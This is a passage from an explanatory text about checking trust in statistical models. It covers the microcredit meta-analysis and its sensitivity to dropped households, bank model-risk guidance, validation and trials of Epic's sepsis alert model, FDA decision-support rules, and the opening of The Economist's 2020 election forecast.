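The analysis used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the program Stan. For a later and richer version of the model, Broderick, Giordano and Meager also computed the posterior by variational inference, correcting for that method's tendency to misstate uncertainty. The two sets of results agreed reasonably well. This agreement supports both the algorithm and the code, because two different methods in different software are unlikely to make the same mistake. It does not test the data or the formulation, since both programs fitted the same model to the same records.

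Other people can repeat the work because the journals that published the seven trials required data sharing, and Meager (2022) deposited the data and code for the richer model in a public archive.

### Small average gains, and larger ones at the top

Meager estimates that access to microcredit raised business profit by an average of $6.80 per household per fortnight, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Households without access earned about $95, so the gain is around 7%. The 95% interval runs from a loss of $3.00 to a gain of $24.50. The average effect has roughly a 15% chance of being negative and no more than a 15% chance of being $13 or more.

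When Meager treated the trials as having one common effect, the estimated rise in revenue was $22.50, with an interval from $4.60 to $40.40 that excludes zero. The hierarchical model estimated a rise of $14.50, with an interval from −$1.40 to $43.50. The simpler common-effect model was more certain because it can't account for microcredit working better in some countries than in others. Three economists who had earlier reviewed the separate results side by side also predicted that combining them would show significant increases in business size and profit, but the hierarchical model didn't confirm this.

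The true effects of microcredit seem to differ less between countries than the published results do. Averaged over several outcomes and measures, about 60% of the variation between the trials' estimates came from sampling error. The remaining variation makes a forecast for an eighth country less certain than the estimate of the average effect.

Meager found that, within countries, microcredit had almost no effect on profit for households that had never run a business. Households with business experience gained much more on average, but the size of their gain was uncertain and varied more between countries.

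An average also doesn't show how the gains are spread. Meager (2022), in *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects*, ranked households by profit and compared those with and without access to microcredit at each percentile. From the fifth to the 75th percentile, the effect was zero, with little uncertainty. Near the top, the effects were large but uncertain. If the lower three-quarters gained nothing, the top quarter would have to gain an average of about $27 each to produce the overall average of $6.80.

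This comparison is between positions in the line, not particular families, so it can't show how many families gained or lost. Part of the flat stretch is presumably households with no business, whose profit is zero with or without access to loans. But the result makes it much harder to argue that microcredit raises the typical household's profits.

### One household in Mexico

The data-dropping check searches for a small group of observations whose removal would change a conclusion. The table shows the results Broderick, Giordano and Meager got when they applied it to each of these trials separately, using a simple comparison of average profit with and without access to microcredit.

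| Trial | Effect on profit, $ per fortnight | Standard error | Observations to drop to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | +37.5 | 19.8 | 14 (1.17%) |
| Ethiopia | +7.3 | 7.9 | 1 (0.03%) |
| India | +16.7 | 11.8 | 6 (0.09%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 | 5.9 | 1 (0.01%) |
| Mongolia | −0.3 | 0.2 | 16 (1.66%) |
| Morocco | +17.5 | 11.4 | 11 (0.20%) |
| Philippines | +66.6 | 78.1 | 9 (0.81%) |

The largest microcredit trial by far, in Mexico, included 16,561 households. Removing just one of them changed the estimated effect on profits from a loss of $4.50 to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of $7.

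If the trial split its households evenly, the change from dropping one household means the household's profit must have differed from its group's average by about $41,000 a fortnight. The recorded profit may be accurate, or somebody may have typed too many zeros. The check doesn't show which, but it gives the analyst a particular record to look up.

None of the seven estimates was statistically significant, so careful readers would already have doubted their signs. But they couldn't have learned from the standard errors alone how few households determined those signs. The estimates for Mexico and the Philippines are both a little less than one standard error from zero, but reversing the sign required removing 0.01% of the data in Mexico and 0.81% in the Philippines. The sensitivity also extended beyond profit, which varies enormously between households. In Bosnia, access to microcredit seemed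 to reduce spending on alcohol, chocolate and cigarettes, but dropping about one household in a thousand made that result statistically insignificant.

The average effects from the richer version of the hierarchical model were still fragile. This version treats households with zero profit, losses and gains separately, and it allows for a few extreme values in the last two groups. It also shares information between countries and uses priors to restrain implausible estimates. Even so, dropping 0.21% of roughly 35,000 observations reversed the sign of the average effect on the size of profits, and dropping 0.09% reversed the sign for losses. Removing nine observations made the effect on profits statistically insignificant.

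Broderick and colleagues describe the estimated variation between trials as more robust than these averages, but the figures that Broderick, Giordano and Meager give are hard to reconcile with that description. When they dropped 0.5% of the data to make the variation as large as possible, the estimated σ rose about elevenfold for losses and sevenfold for profits. When they tried to drop observations to make σ smaller, their approximation failed and σ rose more than fourfold for both. A variance can't fail the check by changing sign, as an average can, but its size matters. If effects differ between countries by several times as much as the model estimates, the seven trials are a much weaker guide to an eighth country.

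### What a policymaker can still conclude

These results settle some decisions fairly well but leave others open. They give little guidance to a government that would subsidise microcredit only if its average effect on profit were positive. The sign of that effect is uncertain in the combined analysis, and in several of the separate analyses it depends on a handful of households.

The answer is clearer for a government that hopes microcredit will lift most poor households out of poverty. In Mexico, the estimated effect was a loss of $4.50, a gain of $0.40 or a gain of $7, depending on which households the researchers dropped. None of these amounts would transform a typical household's life, so the judgement that the average effect is modest is fairly robust. A subsidy of $13 per household per fortnight would also be hard to justify by profit alone, since there is at most a 15% chance that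 average profit would rise by that much.

The trials gave little evidence that microcredit generally harms borrowers. They are also compatible with worthwhile gains for experienced business owners, so a government could reasonably support lending to them while measuring the results. Before relying on either finding, it must judge whether its own lenders and borrowers resemble those in the trials. Meager warns that the findings may not apply to places where researchers could not plausibly have run a randomized trial, possibly including countries at war.

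### Checking models inside a bank

Meager was free to report that the evidence was inconclusive, but a bank has to approve or refuse today's applicants. The people who built the bank's model may also have their reputations or bonuses at stake. At the e-commerce company that Passi and Jackson studied, the people who judged the models were mostly those who had built them or would use them.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks' use of models in the United States. On 17 April 2026 they jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in April 2011.

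The agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The risk is higher for complicated models with many assumptions or poor data, because they are more likely to be wrong. It also depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model and for what purpose. A complicated model that decides which customers receive a leaflet may therefore need less scrutiny than a simple one that approves mortgages.

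The central idea is effective challenge, in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed where needed. They must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A reviewer without the right expertise might not notice that all of the lender's 1,000 training loans went to approved applicants. If her bonus depended on launching the model, she might notice the problem but keep quiet. If she had no influence, she might report it and the bank might use the model anyway.

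The guidance wasn't written around the four steps of Broderick and colleagues, but its main elements correspond to them fairly closely.

| Element of the guidance | What the bank does | Where trust could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data | Data and formulation steps |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's output with what happened | Any step, without showing which |
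| Ongoing monitoring | Looks for changes in clients, products or markets | Data step, as conditions change |
| Validation of vendor models | Tests bought products whose code or data it may not see | Any step hidden by the vendor |
| Effective challenge | Has independent experts question the model and get it changed | Every step |

Conceptual soundness most closely matches the formulation step. A reviewer of the lender's model might ask why it predicts default within one year when many of the loans last five years. For models too complicated to judge by theory, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

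Outcomes analysis tests the whole chain. Suppose the lender's model gives each of 1,000 new borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, and 870 repay. If the borrowers' fortunes were unrelated, chance would typically move the total by about 9 or 10 from the expected 900, so a shortfall of 30 would be a clear sign of trouble. If 87 out of 100 repaid, the shortfall could easily be chance. In practice, though, one factory closure can cause many defaults, so the lender also has to ask whether it had a bad year or has a bad model. Either way, on the lender's terms, the shortfall cuts the average profit per loan from €30 to €9.

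The test provides no information about applicants the bank refused, and its results arrive late. Monitoring can give an earlier warning. For example, if the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 30%, the bank can see the change long before any of them default.

Banks often buy models from vendors who keep the code, the training data or the method secret. The agencies say the same principles apply to these models, and advise banks to learn what they can about the design and data and to keep comparing the model's output with actual results. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the bank's trust has to be mostly extrinsic, based on tests such as running the vendor's model on the bank's own past loans.

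The guidance covers the code step in much less detail. It includes a model's construction and testing in the review of conceptual soundness, but mentions code only when discussing what vendors may withhold. A reviewer could closely follow its advice on assumptions and data without opening the script that reads monthly incomes as yearly ones. Outcomes analysis might eventually expose the bug, but only after the bank had made the loans.

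The guidance goes beyond the four steps in two ways. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, for example by applying it beyond its original purpose. They also advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If a lender's models for scoring applicants, setting interest rates and estimating future losses all use the same income file, one faulty script behind that file will corrupt all three, and their results may appear to confirm one another.

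### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. As a footnote in SR 26-2 explains, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

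An examiner therefore can't object merely because a bank has no independent reviewers. She would have to show that the bank handled its models unsafely, which is easier after a loss than before one. The agencies justify this on the grounds that banks differ widely, so a practice that suits one may not suit another. That is a good argument against a uniform checklist but a weaker one against requiring some independent review, since even a small lender with one important model can have someone other than its builder check it.

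The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They consider smaller banks' own controls generally appropriate for their size, except at those with many or complicated models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year.

This spares small banks a cost that could exceed the losses it would prevent. But a bank's size is an imperfect measure of the harm a model can do. If 100 small banks bought the same faulty scoring model from one vendor, each might reasonably consider its own exposure minor, while the total damage could match that of a faulty model at a very large bank. Applicants to the small banks would be no better protected than applicants to the large one.

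The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculations in a spreadsheet. Without some such exclusion, a bank would have to validate every budget. But simple arithmetic often turns a model's output into a decision. The lender's break-even rate of 86% comes from dividing 600 by 700. If someone typed €60 instead of €600, the spreadsheet would give a break-even rate of 37.5%, and the lender would approve many applicants whom its well-validated model had correctly identified as bad risks.

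JPMorgan's spreadsheet error is a less clear case. The faulty division was simple arithmetic, but it was part of a statistical model of trading losses, which falls within the definition. A sensible reviewer would check the spreadsheet as part of the model, but a bank that wanted to avoid the work could try to argue that it was only a calculation.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies say they excluded them because both are novel and changing rapidly. Banks are still supposed to decide for themselves what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that scores applicants.

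The most basic parts of the guidance don't depend on how a system works, so banks can apply them to language models now. A bank can compare a model's assessments of old applications with what the borrowers later did, and have someone independent review the comparison. A new system's shorter track record is also a reason to check it more closely. There is a case for waiting to write more detailed advice, because advice written for one generation of these systems might not suit the next.

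The boundary will be awkward where a bank combines the two kinds of system. Suppose a language model summarises job histories from applicants' letters, and a conventional model uses the summaries to calculate scores. The guidance covers only the conventional model. A careful reviewer could still examine the summaries, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk. In April 2026 the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including both kinds of AI that the guidance excludes.

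The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. Lenders and examiners now have general principles instead of advice specific to credit scores.

### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This applies to lenders of any size. The Act's duties for these systems had not taken effect by October 2026. When they do, developers will have to manage risks, document their systems, test their accuracy and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They will also have to design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

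These duties cover the data step and the use of the output more explicitly than SR 26-2 does, and authorities will be able to fine companies that ignore them. Applying them still takes judgement. Whether loans from boom years are representative enough depends on what the lender expects next year, and a company could document its data thoroughly without anyone independent asking that question. The Act's category covers the scoring of individuals, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it.

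### Does validation prevent losses?

The American agencies base their advice on supervisory experience and comments from the industry. Their guidance does not compare losses at banks with stricter and looser validation, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Banks with large and risky portfolios have more reason to validate their models strictly, and they might lose more than other banks even if validation helped them.

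The agencies acknowledge that substantial model risk can remain after rigorous validation. Guidance also doesn't guarantee good checks. JPMorgan adopted its faulty value-at-risk model in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared. We can't tell from that case how many other faulty models reviewers stopped, because a bank that rejects a bad model before using it has no loss to report. But a bank can record the faults its reviewers find, the changes that follow, and the errors found only later. If reviewers approve every model and faults keep appearing afterwards, their approval gives a loan officer little reason to trust a model's score.

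## What protects trust in clinical prediction models?

A hospital, like a bank, may buy a model without knowing much about its training data. Errors can do more harm in a hospital, because a wrong prediction can lead to a patient's death, while a bank can absorb a few bad loans.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment improves survival, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had adequately tested it.

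### What the first sepsis model learned

Epic built and checked the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the lender's, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It rescores every patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

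To train its sepsis model, Epic had to decide which past patients had had sepsis and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Both are proxies, like the health-care costs used to measure illness in an earlier example. The billing codes cause a problem in the data step, because hospitals bill differently, and the onset time causes one in the formulation step. A warning is most useful when clinicians haven't recognised that a patient has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, objected that it had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

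The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could therefore raise the patient's score, much as surgical ink raised the skin-cancer classifier's scores.

### The first large outside test

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This measure of discrimination is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

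*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. It used a definition of sepsis closer to the official American ones and excluded scores calculated after sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with nearly 7% of patients picked at random. Staff would therefore have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. If they re-evaluated patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers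 Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the conclusions. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. It also said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that customers could see the full formula.

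The strongest point in this reply is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics. There were about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each of them. If a bedside check takes five minutes, that is a little over three hours of staff time per patient, which many hospitals might accept if staff kept responding to the alerts. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Tuning might have helped, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases while reducing false alarms, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on any one threshold. A hospital's analyst could have learned from the formula that antibiotics were an input, but not how well the model would work on the hospital's patients.

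Another University of Michigan team later tested whether the model was picking up doctors' suspicions. The Becker's article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

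Results also differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results, so a good or bad result at one hospital was weak evidence of how well the model would work at another.

### The second version

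Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and every hospital can train the model on its own past patients. It also uses the published clinical definition Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

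Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly similar to Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. The new version lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

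To catch 60% of cases, the sites still needed very different thresholds, such as 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis patients the model flagged. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients had no usable score in time, and they made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the rest, or about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there.

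The definition of sepsis still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis would therefore count as healthy, and an alert for her as a false alarm.

### Why most alerts are false

The AUROC of 0.92 came from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where only 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the model left 96% of patients without sepsis unflagged. The table applies these rates to 10,000 encounters and then to an imaginary ward where sepsis is much more common.

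| Per 10,000 encounters | MetroHealth (1.8% sepsis) | Imaginary ward (20% sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 2,000 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 108 | 1,200 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 72 | 800 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,820 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 393 | 320 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 22% | 79% |

At MetroHealth, the model wrongly flags only 4% of patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis 55 to one, so there are more than three false alarms for every correct one. Using unrounded data, the researchers calculated that 20% of alerts were correct. At the other sites, the share ranged from 13% to 26%.

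Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, for example for eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more likely to be right. A better remedy is to respond to alerts in a way that is quick and low-risk. Four false alarms for each true one may be tolerable if an alert sends a nurse to take another look, but if it automatically starts antibiotics, many patients would receive drugs they don't need.

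### Testing a model before anyone acts on it

In external validation, researchers test a model on patients from places that didn't supply its training data. This mainly checks the data step, but it can also expose a fault in the formulation if the researchers choose their own definition of the outcome, as they did in 2021. Local validation is the same test on a hospital's own patients, and the main argument for it is that sites differ.

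Many hospitals skip local validation. In a 2025 analysis of a national survey, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. It is harder to show that validation improves care. The second Epic model was clearly better than the first, but the 2021 paper can't explain all of the improvement. According to Becker's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic had started work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the paper appeared.

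In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the scores without showing them to staff, so the model cannot influence the outcomes it predicts. The trial tests the data step on current patients. It also tests some of the code, such as the scripts that match the hospital's names for laboratory tests to the model's inputs.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran such a trial of the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and stored its scores for 198,494 encounters in 2024. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, but it flagged 21% of all encounters. About one flagged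 patient in nine had sepsis, and no threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

The overall AUROC was 0.89, but two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The overall figure would mislead a hospital that wanted the alert mainly for its wards.

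The model's measured performance in the trial also depended on the definition of sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Yet at a comparable threshold, only about 7% of alerts were correct under the Medicare definition, because fewer than half as many cases met it as met Sepsis-3.

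Silent trials aren't always practical. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts. A silent trial also can't show what doctors would do with the scores. Nobody appears to have compared patients' outcomes at hospitals with and without such trials.

### What reporting standards add

Researchers can't check a published model if its paper doesn't explain how the outcome was defined or which patients were left out. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for papers that develop or test prediction models. It covers details such as where the data came from, how the outcome was defined, how missing values were handled and how the model performed in different groups. These mostly concern the data and formulation steps, though the checklist also covers whether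 the code is available. Both of the 2026 sepsis papers followed it.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers have to describe, among other things, how users were trained, how often they followed the system's advice and what errors occurred. The guideline therefore covers how people use the output, which TRIPOD+AI mostly omits.

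Researchers don't always follow reporting standards. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) examined 152 papers on clinical prediction models built with machine learning, and found that the typical paper met about 39% of the requirements of TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI. TRIPOD was written for older statistical methods, which may explain some of the gaps. Complete reporting helps other people find problems sooner, but it can't make a bad model good, and it offers little protection against false data of the kind behind the Duke cancer predictors.

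### Trials that measure what happens to patients

A model can pass all these tests without helping anyone, because staff may ignore its alerts or already be treating the patients it flags. A randomised trial compares patients treated with and without the model, so it tests the whole process from data to decision.

Comparisons over time are easier to run but can mislead. One hospital found that the odds of dying of sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 diagnosed patients used to die. If staff now also diagnose 50 patients with milder sepsis, 2 of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to under 15% even though no lives have been saved.

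Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the first Epic model in a small randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department. They assigned about 600 patients to ordinary care or to care in which both doctors and pharmacists received the alert. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, the project team says that after five months they thought withholding the alert from anyone in the department would be unethical.

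That is a strong conclusion to draw from 600 patients at one hospital. Still, a model that did badly in Michigan seems to have helped in Cleveland, where staff had carefully planned who would respond and how. The model also discriminated better in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.77 among emergency patients in a later study.

A sepsis alert can be useful without machine learning. Arabi and colleagues (2025) tested an alert that used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness. The trial included about 60,000 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, and the wards switched the alert on in random order. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. A hospital considering a complicated model should therefore compare it with a simple rule as well as with no alert.

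The Swedish MASAI trial, one of the largest randomised trials of AI in medical care, tested AI in breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists could see the ratings and, for the riskiest images, the system's marks on suspicious areas.

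| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, while false positives rose only from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that this rate was 12% lower with AI, with an interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval stayed below that limit, they could conclude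 that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

This is good evidence for screening programmes that resemble the Swedish one. The trial took place in one region, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might follow the system's mistakes more often. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The trial also hasn't shown whether fewer women die. Another hospital could reasonably decide from these results that the system is worth trying, but it would still need to check the system on its own machines and patients.

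### Monitoring after deployment

Like banks, hospitals can monitor their models for signs that conditions have changed. In spring 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the Epic model's sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Counting alerts was enough to show that something had changed, long before anyone could have measured the model's accuracy. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off that April.

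A model's accuracy is harder to monitor once staff respond to its alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection so early that the patient never develops organ failure, the patient won't meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as a false alarm even though it helped. Conversely, an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and that patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly.

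Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard solution. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model came into use, which is some reassurance. A hospital could also withhold the alerts for a small random share of patients and compare the outcomes, but staff who believe the alerts save lives may refuse.

### What American rules leave to hospitals

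The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
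3. It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace that judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion matters most for a sepsis alert. FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet it, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The agency cites automation bias, or overreliance, which can also mean doing nothing because no alert appeared. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA meeting in March, officials gave the example of software that predicts heart trouble. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates long-term risk from ordinary records, but it does intend to oversee one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours,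 and by the same reasoning a sepsis alert is a device.

The guidance is not binding, however, and a product can be a device in principle without the agency having reviewed it. The first Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals without that review.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails it, but the agency won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the developer wrongly judges that only one option is appropriate, the hospital may be the first to find out.

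For exempt software, the agency recommends that developers describe the training data and validation results in plain language, so that professionals can judge whether the software suits their patients. A busy doctor is unlikely to compare the training population with her own patients, so the hospital needs to make that comparison before it buys the software.

FDA's separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes to devices that the agency has already authorised. A developer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the agency accepts the plan when it reviews the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. This lets the developer retrain a model when patients change, instead of leaving an outdated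 one in use while it waits for permission.

Such a plan would suit a model that every hospital trains on its own records, but the agency would then review the training method, not each hospital's finished model. Two hospitals could follow the same approved method and end up with models that need very different thresholds, as Michigan and Emory did. Each hospital would still have to choose its threshold, test the model on its own patients and decide who responds to its alerts.

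## What protects trust in election forecasts?

Readers of election forecasts depend on the forecasters' own checks and on outsiders who can examine the work. A forecaster of American presidential elections gets only one result every four years, while a hospital can check a model's scores against thousands of patients before anyone acts on them. No regulator has to approve the election model either. Broderick and colleagues' second case study, *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 election, illustrates both kinds of check, because the team published a faulty version and later explained how it found the faults.

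### From polls to a probability

In spring 2020 the statistician Andrew Gelman, the graduate student Merlin Heidemanns and *The Economist*'s data journalist G. Elliott Morris began building a model that would forecast the presidential vote in every state and update as polls came in. They needed state forecasts because nearly every state gives all its Electoral College votes to the candidate who wins there.

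For the data step, the forecasters collected national polls, state polls, economic statistics and past election results. Their main worry was non-response. A poll of 1,000 people typically misses a candidate's share by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone, and averaging 100 such polls cuts this to about 0.16. But averaging doesn't remove the error that arises when one party's supporters are less willing to answer. Suppose voters are evenly split, but 10% of Democrats and only 9% of Republicans respond. Polls will then tend to show the Democrat with 52.6%, a false lead of more than five points. Pollsters adjust for age, education and other traits, but this works only if the Republicans who answer resemble those who don't.

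In the formulation step, the team built on Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013), whose forecasts start out as accurate as a historical model's and improve as polls accumulate. The historical part of the new model used what forecasters call fundamentals, which include income growth, presidential approval and incumbency (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, 2020). In June, the fundamentals might predict 52% for a candidate and the polls 55%. If each prediction has a standard error of 3 points, after allowing for voters changing their minds before November, the combined forecast is 53.5%. By November, the polls' standard error might be 1.5 points, which would give them four times the weight of the fundamentals and produce a forecast of 54.4%.

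The published version of the paper, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, gives the formula that connects each poll to public opinion. It uses the same curve that turned a borrower's total into a chance of repayment. For a poll respondent, the total is

opinion in that state on that day + effects of how the pollster works + noise + polling error in that state

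The final term is the same for every poll in a state, so it represents error that averaging can't remove. The model also has to specify how these errors correlate across states. There are 1,225 pairs of states and only a few past elections with plenty of state polls, so the team couldn't estimate all the correlations from data and had to make strong assumptions.

The last two steps were easier. The model ran in minutes and needed only daily updates, so the team could use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without looking for a faster approximation. The team still worried about the code, mainly its own scripts, one of which set up the correlations between states.

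### Why shared errors matter

If a candidate leads by 2 points in each of three states, and each lead has a standard error of 3 points, the candidate has about a 75% chance of winning each state. The chance of winning all three depends on whether the states' errors are related.

| Correlation between the errors | Wins all three states | Wins at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 42% | 98% |
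| 0.5 | 53% | 93% |
| 1 (move together) | 75% | 75% |

A candidate who must win all three states has a better chance if the errors in those states move together, but a candidate who needs only one has a worse chance. A model that treats the errors as independent therefore makes the candidate who needs only one look almost certain to win. A favourite with many routes to victory, as Joe Biden had in 2020, is closer to that position. If the assumed correlations are too weak, errors in different states cancel out in the model's simulations when they wouldn't in a real election.

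### A probability that looked too high

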